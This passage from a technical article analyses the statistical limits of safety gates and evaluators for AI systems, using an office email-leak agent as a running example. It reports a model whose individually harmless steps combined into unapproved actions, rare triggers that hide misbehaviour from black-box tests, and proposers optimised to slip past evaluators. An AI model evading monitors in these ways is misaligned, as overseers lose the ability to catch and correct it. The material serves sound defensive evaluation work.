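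If βₙ = 0.01/n², for example, the inequality limits the acceptance rates for safe changes to a total of about 0.45 over infinitely many steps. Even if every proposal were safe, the system would accept fewer than one on average. Scrivens proves that the total is finite for every schedule of the form c/nᵖ with p above 1, provided the overlap is large enough. This includes the error budget ε/(k(k + 1)).

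Scrivens answers the possible objection that no real system needs infinitely many improvements by arguing that a more practical requirement is even harder to meet. With the same two bell curves, a gate that accepts at least 10% of safe changes at every step must also accept at least 1.1% of unsafe ones at every step, so the sum of the βₙ is infinite.

The theorem has an exception when βₙ falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/(n(ln n)²). The sum of βₙ is still finite, but the inequality no longer guarantees that the total acceptance of safe changes is finite. Scrivens acknowledges that the best possible gate could then satisfy both conditions. With the two bell curves it does, because the ratio of 1 − αₙ to βₙ eventually grows faster than any power of ln n. Learned gates are therefore not always incompatible with the two conditions.

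### The limit over a finite period

Scrivens's more practical result covers all schedules. Suppose there are T steps and the βₙ may add up to at most R. For two bell curves whose centres are Δ standard deviations apart, the acceptance rates for safe changes can add up to at most

T × Φ(Φ⁻¹(R/T) + Δ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. By a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no gate with the same miss rate accepts more safe changes than one with a cut-off on ℓ. The best plan is to allow the same miss rate R/T at every step, because each extra bit of risk buys less acceptance than the one before.

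With a million steps, R = 1 and Δ = 1, the limit is about 87 useful acceptances. Scrivens compares this with 500,000 for a gate that never accepts an unsafe change and accepts half of the safe ones.

The same calculation gives a less drastic result for the office. A β of 2% and an α of 1% correspond to bell curves 4.4 standard deviations apart. To meet the target of 1% over a year, the office would have to lower the cut-off until the evaluator flagged about 30% of harmless drafts, or 150 a day instead of five. To meet it over ten years, the evaluator would have to flag about half. Longer guarantees require flagging more harmless drafts, and a β of exactly zero would require blocking every draft.

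These figures depend on the extreme ends of the bell curves, which the office couldn't check without tens of thousands of unsafe drafts.

### The base rate and the size of the budget

The expected number of unsafe acceptances depends on the share of proposals that are unsafe as well as on the βₙ. If that share is π at every step, the expected number is π times the sum of the βₙ. Scrivens's condition is cautious because it works for any base rate, but it can be far stricter than necessary. If only 0.1% of proposals were unsafe, the βₙ could add up to 1,000 before the expected number of unsafe acceptances reached one.

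A finite sum is also a weak guarantee of safety. With R = 1 spread evenly over a million steps, the chance of accepting at least one unsafe change is 63% if all the proposals are unsafe. If about 81% are unsafe, as in the robot experiment described below, the chance is 56%. A system whose first unsafe change could be irreversible would need a much smaller R.

The table shows how much the limit of 87 depends on such assumptions. All rows are for a million steps.

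| Assumptions | Allowed miss rate per step | Most useful acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| R = 1, Δ = 1 | 1 in a million | 87 |
| R = 0.01, for a chance of at most 1% of any unsafe acceptance | 1 in 100 million | 2 |
| One expected unsafe acceptance, with 0.1% of proposals unsafe | 1 in 1,000 | 18,300 |
| Δ = 0.091, the largest separation Scrivens measured | 1 in a million | 1.6 |
| 25 independent measurements of each change, each with Δ = 1 | 1 in a million | 597,000 |

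The last row is possible because combining 25 independent measurements raises the separation from 1 to 5. The Statistical Gödel Machine relies on the same effect when it collects fresh evidence on each proposal. Scrivens points out that a group of classifiers that must all agree is itself a classifier, so the theorem still applies, but the limit it sets for the group may be higher than the perfect gate's 500,000. The main difficulty is getting independent measurements, because a judge often repeats its own mistakes and different judges often share them.

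### The ball verifier

Scrivens's alternative is a gate that accepts only small changes to a system that already has a safety margin. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tests it on a small neural network that steers a simulated robot past three round obstacles. The network has 240 parameters. The method has three steps:

1. Run the starting network on 100 fixed routes and record how close the robot comes to any obstacle. This is the margin m, here 0.326.
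2. Find a number L such that moving the parameters by a distance x never shifts the robot's path by more than Lx. L is called a Lipschitz constant, and here it is 44.57.
3. Accept a changed network only if its parameters are within r = m/L of the starting ones, here 0.0073.

The accepted parameters form a ball around the starting point. Within it, the path shifts by less than Lr = m, so the robot can't reach an obstacle on those routes. If L is right, β is exactly zero. The gate only has to measure a distance, which takes 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 for simulating the routes.

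The guarantee covers only the 100 routes. If these were a fresh random sample, a network that completed them all without a collision would have a collision rate of at most 3% on new routes, with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't apply, because Scrivens chose the starting network from 5,000 random ones based on its margin on these same routes.

Scrivens replies that a learned gate is also reliable only on the kind of data used to train it, and that the ball's guarantee is at least exact within its domain. That is a fair defence of the method, but it would not help the office much, because the office needs a guarantee about emails that nobody has written yet.

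### Why the ball escapes the theorem

The ball is a set of changes that the gate accepts, like the set accepted by a classifier. Scrivens's proof shows that if safe and unsafe changes overlap, no such set can include safe changes and still have a zero miss rate. The proof doesn't rule out the ball because safe and unsafe changes don't overlap in the space where the ball is defined. The ball contains safe parameters and, if L is right, no unsafe ones.

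The theorem therefore doesn't apply to any gate that sees all the parameters, including a learned one. It applies to gates that see only a summary in which safe and unsafe changes look alike. The ball differs because the system has a margin and a limit on how fast that margin can shrink. Scrivens comes close to this point when he lists, among the exceptions, systems that restrict their changes to a region verified in advance.

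In the office example, the overlap comes from ambiguous text. "Heron is on for Tuesday" is harmless if Heron is a restaurant and a leak if it is the secret acquisition. An evaluator that reads only those words must either block the sentence in both cases or pass it in both. To do better, it would need other information, such as a list of project names.

The office could also build a check like the ball. It would automatically pass emails that match an approved template, such as a meeting confirmation where only the date and time vary, once somebody has established that every version of the template is safe. It would have no false negatives and would prevent false alarms on routine emails. But if all 182.5 unsafe drafts a year fall outside the templates, they still go to the text evaluator, and the office should still expect 3.65 leaks a year.

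### The robot experiments

Scrivens's two papers are single-author preprints, and there seems to be no independent replication or detailed response yet. Scrivens reports that all 18 learned gates in the experiments failed the two conditions. One fixed gate accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones over 500 steps. A second gate, which Scrivens retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. A deeper network fitted its 1,000 training examples perfectly but accepted many unsafe changes in the test. For all five classifiers tested on a simulated running robot, the summed acceptance rate was higher for unsafe changes than for safe ones.

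This is good evidence that these classifiers were poor at the task, but weaker evidence for the theorem, because any gate with a constant miss rate above zero automatically fails the first condition. Some of the classifiers also received all 240 parameters, in which case the overlap assumption fails if the ball is sound.

The ball gate accepted all 500 proposed changes, and none was unsafe. A gate that accepted everything would have had the same result. The changes were also about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers judged. The ball gate accepts fewer than one in a million changes of that larger size, so the figure of 500,000 useful acceptances in a million assumes that the system proposes much smaller changes.

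Small changes also limit how much the system can improve. It can satisfy the second condition by making endless adjustments inside one ball without ever getting much better. When Scrivens chose the changes to improve performance, it rose about 3% by the time the network neared the edge of the ball.

To go further, the method tests the network at its new position, estimates a new L, and draws a new ball. Ten balls in a row improved the robot's performance by about 10%, but the margin shrank from 0.357 to 0.050 in the run that Scrivens describes in detail. In one of five runs of a harder version, with a simulated arm and added obstacles, the gate accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks, which could not have happened if the margin and L had both been correct.

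### Tests on language models

Scrivens also tried the ball on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with 147,456 adjustable parameters. The model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. The test shows whether the model still works, but not whether its output is harmful.

All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe. Alone, this supports only a 95% upper bound of about 6% on the share of such changes that are unsafe. Of the 100 changes outside the ball, 92 were also safe. The changes inside moved the perplexity by at most 0.05, and it would have had to rise by 16.31 to cross the limit, so none came close to testing the boundary.

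The stronger claim of zero misses depends on L, which Scrivens estimated by changing the parameters in 100 random directions and multiplying the result by five for safety. This estimate can still be far too low. If perplexity rises along only one direction, a random direction typically picks up 1/384 of the slope, where 384 is the square root of the number of parameters (147,456). The largest of 100 samples would then be too low by a factor of about 140, far more than the safety factor of five.

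Scrivens also capped the radius at 2.53, half the length of the parameter vector, rather than using m/L, which would have been about 97. The smaller ball would make up for the error in this simple example, but that wasn't the purpose of the cap.

The companion paper applies the method to Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, during 200 steps of training. Scrivens tested its safety with 10 adversarial prompts. The ball check accepted 158 steps without a test, and the model passed the test on each of the other 42. With 50 prompts, the ball check accepted 151 steps, and the model failed 20 of the 49 tests and was unsafe at the end. Either a ball contained an unsafe model, or the training run kept a change that had failed the test.

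Scrivens concludes from the similar acceptance rates that the zero-miss guarantee doesn't depend on the choice of test. The rates may instead show that the ball depends little on what the test measures. The margin was 1.0, apparently the share of prompts that the model handled safely. With 50 prompts, this share changes in jumps of 0.02, and even a tiny change to the parameters could make one safe answer unsafe, so no Lipschitz constant can limit how fast the share changes.

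### Zero misses if an assumption holds

For networks of up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens also derives L mathematically instead of estimating it, and calls the resulting guarantee unconditional, though it covers only the fixed test routes. For the largest network, the derived constant gives a radius of 0.00003, nearly 800 times smaller than the radius from the estimated constant, so the gate can accept only minute changes. Scrivens describes calculating a usable constant for large language models as an open problem.

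Scrivens answers the objection that an estimated L makes the ball as uncertain as a classifier by saying that the two can fail in different ways. Better estimates can make the ball's assumption more secure, but no amount of training gets a classifier to zero misses when the groups overlap. The ball does have an advantage, similar to that of the digit rule that may be perfect. If there is a 1% chance that L is too low, the chance of ever accepting an unsafe change within that ball is at most 1%, however many changes the system proposes.

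The advantage shrinks as the system moves from ball to ball, because each new L could be too low. If each has a 1% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one of ten is too low could be as high as 10%. After 100 balls, the union bound reaches 100% and gives no useful limit on the chance of error.

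## When a measured false-negative rate stops holding

Scrivens's ball gives no guarantee for routes outside its test set, and a measured miss rate similarly describes only how an evaluator performs on the unsafe drafts that testers gave it. If the agent later writes different unsafe drafts, β can rise, as in the earlier example with code names, and the bounds that depend on β may no longer hold.

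### A change in the mix of violations

Suppose the office tests a different text evaluator on 1,000 unsafe drafts, of which 950 quote a confidential document and 50 use a code name. The evaluator misses 10 of the quotations, about 1%, and 20 of the code names, or 40%. Its overall miss rate is

β = 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.03

with a 95% upper bound of about 4%. The company then begins several secret negotiations, and the share of unsafe drafts that use code names rises from 5% to 40%. The miss rate becomes

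β = 0.60 × 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.40 ≈ 0.17

The office should now expect about 30 leaks a year instead of five. The 4% bound was correct for the tested mix, and testing more drafts from that mix would only have brought the bound closer to 3%.

The flags give some warning that the mix of leaks has changed. The evaluator caught about one code-name leak every two months before the change, and it catches three or four a month afterwards. The office can estimate the new mix by dividing the number of caught leaks of each kind by the share of that kind that the evaluator catches (99% for quotations, 60% for code names). This estimate is wrong if those shares have changed too, and it omits any kind of leak that the evaluator always misses.

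Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how often a change in the mix of cases breaks a certified limit. Their limit applies to the share of errors among accepted cases, which corresponds to the share of sent emails that are leaks. They set cut-offs using Clopper–Pearson bounds and a betting method, each of which allows at most a 10% chance of exceeding the limit. In simulated data with six groups of varying difficulty, the error rate exceeded the limit in at most 1% of trials when calibration and test data both included all six groups. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, the error rate exceeded the limit in 9–30% of trials. The data and methods were otherwise the same, so the change of groups must have caused the extra failures.

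They also tested a detector of AI-generated images on pictures from seven image generators, calibrating on four and testing on the other three. The error rate never exceeded the 20% limit when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators. It exceeded the limit in 21% of trials with two of them and in every trial with all three.

Unfamiliar kinds of input can cause even larger changes. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) reports results for a gate that rejects images on which an object detector is likely to overlook people. The detector missed 15.5% of the people in ordinary photographs that the gate accepted. With the same cut-off, it missed an average of 65.8% across six unfamiliar kinds of image, from 28.6% for weather scenes to 88.1% for tattoos.

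### The total variation penalty

If the office can limit how much its unsafe drafts have changed, it can keep the old bound and add a penalty. Let P be the distribution of unsafe drafts in the test and Q the distribution in use. The total variation distance between them is

TV(P, Q) = the largest difference |P(A) − Q(A)| over all sets of drafts A

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each possible draft. If the mix of drafts within the quotations and within the code-name drafts stays the same, and only the shares of these two groups change, the distance is ½(|0.95 − 0.60| + |0.05 − 0.40|) = 0.35.

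The drafts that the evaluator misses are one such set A. The probability of that set therefore differs by at most the distance, so

β in use ≤ β in the test + TV(P, Q)

In the example, this gives 0.03 + 0.35, or 38%, although the true miss rate is 17%. The penalty covers the worst case, in which the evaluator would have caught every draft that left the mix and misses every draft that replaced it. Here, 35% of the mix shifted from a kind of draft with a 1% miss rate to one with a 40% miss rate, which raises β by 0.35 × 0.39, or about 14 percentage points.

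*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that the same penalty applies to a cut-off chosen by conformal risk control and to a bound that holds with a stated confidence. Even with the penalty added, the guarantee from conformal risk control holds only on average over calibration samples, as *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out.

Even a small distance matters when the target is strict. The office's yearly target requires a β of about 0.000055, so the distance would also have to be below 0.000055. At that limit, fewer than about one unsafe draft in 18,000 could change from a kind the evaluator catches to a kind it misses.

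Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, call such a distance impractical to estimate without knowing the two probability distributions. Two samples of emails, for example, contain almost no identical texts, so comparing them directly gives a distance near 1 even if nothing has changed. The office could compare the evaluator's scores instead, since the score alone determines whether a draft passes. But it would need the scores of unsafe drafts in current use, including the ones the evaluator missed. Correia and Louizos derive bounds that need only unlabelled data, but their main bounds average the error over every possible target from 0% to 100%. That average could be small even if the error at a target of 2% is large.

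Using a monitor can also change what it has to monitor. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, study robots that switch to a backup plan when a monitor decides that their vision has become unreliable. In one simulation, a vision system trained on clear mornings guided an aircraft as it taxied down a runway, and the aircraft ran off the side in all 20 runs after it began to rain. They prove that the monitor's miss rate is at most

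b + 1/(n + 1) + TV

where b is the target and n the number of failures used for calibration. They add that nobody can bound the last term tightly without further assumptions.

One reason is that switching to the backup plan affects what the robot sees next. The paper's remedy is to collect the calibration data while the robot uses the same controller and backup plan, with a perfect alarm in place of the monitor. If the surroundings also stay the same, the distance is zero. The office has the same problem if it collects its test drafts before it installs the gate, because those drafts will not include any that the agent rewrote after a block.

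### A hazard screen tested on new families

*CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) applied the penalty to a system that screens DNA-synthesis orders for hazards. Using 200 known hazards, Hasan left out each of ten biological families in turn. Each time, he used conformal risk control to set a cut-off for a target miss rate of 5%, with 51 to 58 hazards from other families as calibration data. He then tested the screen on the 5 to 29 hazards in the family left out.

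It missed none of them in any family. The certified ceiling on the miss rate is the 5% target plus the estimated distance. The distances ranged from 0.19 to 0.44, so the ceilings ranged from 24% to 49%. The table shows three of the ten families, and its last column gives the Clopper–Pearson bound from the test results alone.

| Hazards in the family left out | Misses | Estimated distance | Certified ceiling | 95% upper bound from the test alone |
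|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 0.19 | 24% | 10% |
| 13 | 0 | 0.36 | 41% | 21% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.44 | 49% | 45% |

For all ten families, the test results alone give a lower figure than the ceiling. The results are encouraging but don't support a miss rate near zero. Neither figure applies to an eleventh family whose distance nobody has estimated. Even if the ten families were a random sample, zero failures in ten would be consistent with up to 26% of families producing misses in a test like this.

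The distances are also uncertain. Hasan estimated them by comparing histograms of the screen's scores and acknowledges that this gives a coarse approximation, not an upper bound. With so few cases per family, even two samples from the same distribution would have different histograms, so some of the measured distance is probably noise.

Hasan concludes that the main obstacle to stricter guarantees is the amount of calibration data. With about 55 calibration hazards, the lowest possible target is 1.77%, and a target of 0.1% would require at least 999. But even at that target, the ceilings would still be about 19% to 44% if the distances stayed the same. More hazards from the same families would not solve this, though hazards from more families might. The guarantee also does not cover orders designed to get past the screen.

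### Conditions that are rare in tests and common in use

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) describes a general limit on tests that use only a system's outputs. It applies when the system behaves badly only under a certain condition, called a trigger, which is rare in tests and common in use. The paper introduces the limit with the example of a car that might perform well in tests with hardly any snow and then be driven on snowy roads every winter day.

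For the office, the trigger could be that a draft concerns one particular acquisition. Suppose 1 in 10,000 unsafe drafts in the test collection concern it, but 30% of unsafe drafts do once negotiations begin. One evaluator misses 2% of unsafe drafts on every topic. A second misses every unsafe draft about the acquisition and 2% of those on every other topic, so its β in use is about 31%.

If testers try 1,000 unsafe drafts, there is a 90% chance that none will be about the acquisition. In that case, the two evaluators' results are indistinguishable, so any estimate of β in use must be wrong by at least 14.7 percentage points, half the gap between the two miss rates, for one of the evaluators. A better statistical method can't help, because the test results contain no information about the difference between them.

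Srivastava proves a more cautious general version. Let a be the share of test cases that meet the condition, d the share in use, and L the difference in average loss between cases that meet the condition and cases that don't. (Srivastava writes ε for a and δ for d.) For any method based on m random tests, the average error for at least one of the two systems is at least

(dL/4)(1 − a)ᵐ

In the example, L is 0.98 and the bound is about 6.7 percentage points. The bound stays close to its maximum as long as ma, the expected number of test cases that meet the condition, is well below 1. Testers need about 3/a tests, here 30,000, for a 95% chance of seeing even one such case. One case would reveal that the problem exists but give only a rough idea of its size.

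The formula is hard to use as a stopping rule, because testers who have never thought of a condition can't know how rare it is in their tests. If they suspect a problem with acquisitions, they can write drafts about them. Srivastava also gives a bound for testers who choose their own inputs, but in the example it is only about 0.002 percentage points. In the proof, the condition is scattered at random, which makes it as rare in use as in testing. Another result shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, some conditions could be practically impossible for testers to find. All these results concern worst cases, and Srivastava does not claim that ordinary trained models behave this way.

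### What access to internals changes

A tester who can inspect a model's internal state may be able to build a probe, a program that detects when the condition is active. The tester can then count how often the condition occurs in use without waiting for a visible failure. Let γ be the share of triggered cases that the probe recognises plus the share of other cases that it correctly clears, minus 1. Srivastava states that the following number of samples is enough to estimate the risk in use to within an error e, with confidence 1 − η:

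18 log(12/η) / (γ²e²)

The tester needs this many samples from use and the same number from testing. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of case, γ is 0.8. An estimate within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence then requires about 62,000 samples from use and 62,000 from testing. According to the proof, a smaller number, 2 log(6/η) / (γ²e²), which is about 6,000 in this example, is not sufficient.

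The corrected formula still warrants caution because its proof appears to contain another error in how it accounts for the probe's mistakes. If 1% of test cases are triggered and the evaluator misses all of these and no others, the published correction, with the same 90% probe, would put the miss rate on triggered cases at about 9% instead of the true 100%.

The method also requires samples from actual use, which don't exist until the system is in use. If the office has such samples and can label them, it may not need the formula. About 740 random unsafe drafts from current use would be enough to estimate β to within 5 points with 95% confidence. A probe could still help find the drafts that reviewers should read first.

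### Failures that tests had not captured

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a model built for very long tasks failed in ways that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. Staff noticed the failures during limited, monitored internal use, and OpenAI paused access. It then built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model further, added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access.

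In some of the failures, each step looked acceptable, but together the steps did something the company would not have approved. A miss rate for single actions doesn't cover such cases, because no single action counts as a violation. The office would face the same problem if an agent revealed a secret across five harmless-looking emails. It would have to define the violation over a series of emails and measure β again for each series as a whole.

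OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is good evidence of improvement on known failures. However, the account gives no counts, so readers can't calculate a bound on the miss rate, and a test built from past incidents leaves out any failures that staff didn't notice.

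A proposer that somebody has optimised against the evaluator can also raise β, because optimisation favours proposals that the evaluator misses.

### When to discard the bound

The office should decide in advance which changes make its measured β invalid. Otherwise, people may be tempted to explain each change away when it happens.

| Change | Why the old β may be wrong | What the office needs |
|---|---|---|
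| Known kinds of leak occur in different proportions | The average gives each kind the wrong weight | The new proportions and a miss rate for each kind |
| A new kind of leak appears | The test contained no examples | Unsafe drafts of that kind |
| The rules on what is confidential change | The same text may now be a leak | New labels |
| Somebody changes the agent or optimises it against the evaluator | It may write different unsafe drafts | Unsafe drafts from the new agent |
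| Somebody changes the evaluator's model, prompt or cut-off | The test measured a different evaluator | A new test on fresh drafts |
| Designers use the test drafts to improve the evaluator | The drafts are no longer independent of it | Drafts that the designers haven't seen |

### Recalibration

If only the proportions have changed, the office can reuse its old labels with new weights. In the example with 60% quotations and 40% code names, the reweighted estimate of β is 17%. Allowing for sampling error in both miss rates, the office can be 95% confident that β is at most 23%. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends reweighting to calibration data that keep arriving, but assumes the correct weights are given.

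In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that sorts users' requests and withholds an answer when it is unsure. The target was for 90% of its answers to be correct. When requests outside its scope rose to 30% of the total, only 75.3% of its answers were correct. Exact reweighting raised this to 93.5%, but the classifier then answered only 45.5% of requests.

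Reweighting can't help when the requests look the same but the correct answers have changed. The office would face this problem if "Heron" stopped being a public product name and became the name of a secret project. In the experiments, fresh labels restored 91.3% accuracy after a shift of 5% severity, but roughly halved the number of answers. At 10% severity, the recalibrated classifier answered nothing. Priye and colleagues also found that monitoring detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

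Recalibration can be slow for the office too. The agent takes about ten months to write the 149 unsafe drafts that a 2% target requires at 95% confidence, and the office would first have to find the ones the evaluator passed. If the office's business changes every few months, it will have to write test drafts for each new project instead of waiting for real ones. Repeated recalibrations also need a shared error budget.

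### Fresh test data after every change

Even a secret set of test drafts becomes less reliable with use, because designers learn a little about it each time they see a score and change something in response. The drafts may also be in the new model's training data.

Talwar (2026) concludes in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* that when testers see only a model's outputs on test cases it may have trained on, they can evaluate it accurately only if a small number of cases make up nearly all of its use. A transit company's chatbot, for example, might get the same question about monthly passes thousands of times, and if it answers correctly, it doesn't matter whether it memorised the answer. Office emails vary much more, so a model that had memorised 1,000 test drafts could get a perfect score and still miss a leak in a new one.

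After every change to the agent or the evaluator, the office therefore needs to retest with unsafe drafts that neither the designers nor the models have seen. It should also record which versions it tested and what mix of drafts it used. An audit of passed emails can supplement the test, but the office would have to read a very large sample to find rare misses.

### Miss rates for the worst group

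The office can guard against changes in the mix by reporting a conditional guarantee, with a separate bound for each kind of leak. In the example, it can be 95% confident that the evaluator misses at most 1.9% of quotations and at most 55% of code-name drafts. As long as those two miss rates stay the same, β is at most 55% for any mix of the two kinds. This bound is much weaker than the overall bound of 4%, but it would still have held after the negotiations began.

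Priye and colleagues calculate how much more data testers need to bound the error rate separately for each group. To have an 80% chance of showing that a true error rate of 5% is at most 10%, with 95% confidence overall, testers need 179 cases for one group, or 450 for each of fifty groups. If the true rate is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407. The same calculation applies to miss rates, so the office should choose a few broad kinds of leak that it can test with enough cases.

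An office could also set a separate cut-off for each group and use the strictest one everywhere. Zhou and Wang tried this in their simulation, with three groups for calibration and three new ones for testing. For the Clopper–Pearson method with a 10% limit, the share of trials that exceeded the limit fell from 27% to 1%, but the share of cases the system accepted fell from 62% to 2%. With so few cases accepted, the office might have to review nearly all its email by hand. The method still gives no formal guarantee for a group missing from calibration.

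Zhou and Wang recommend that researchers report how they split their data and how often the limit fails over repeated splits, with random splits as a comparison. For the office, a useful report would list, for each kind of leak, the number of drafts tested, the number missed and the upper bound on β. It should also name the kinds nobody has tested, for which the only safe upper bound is 100%.
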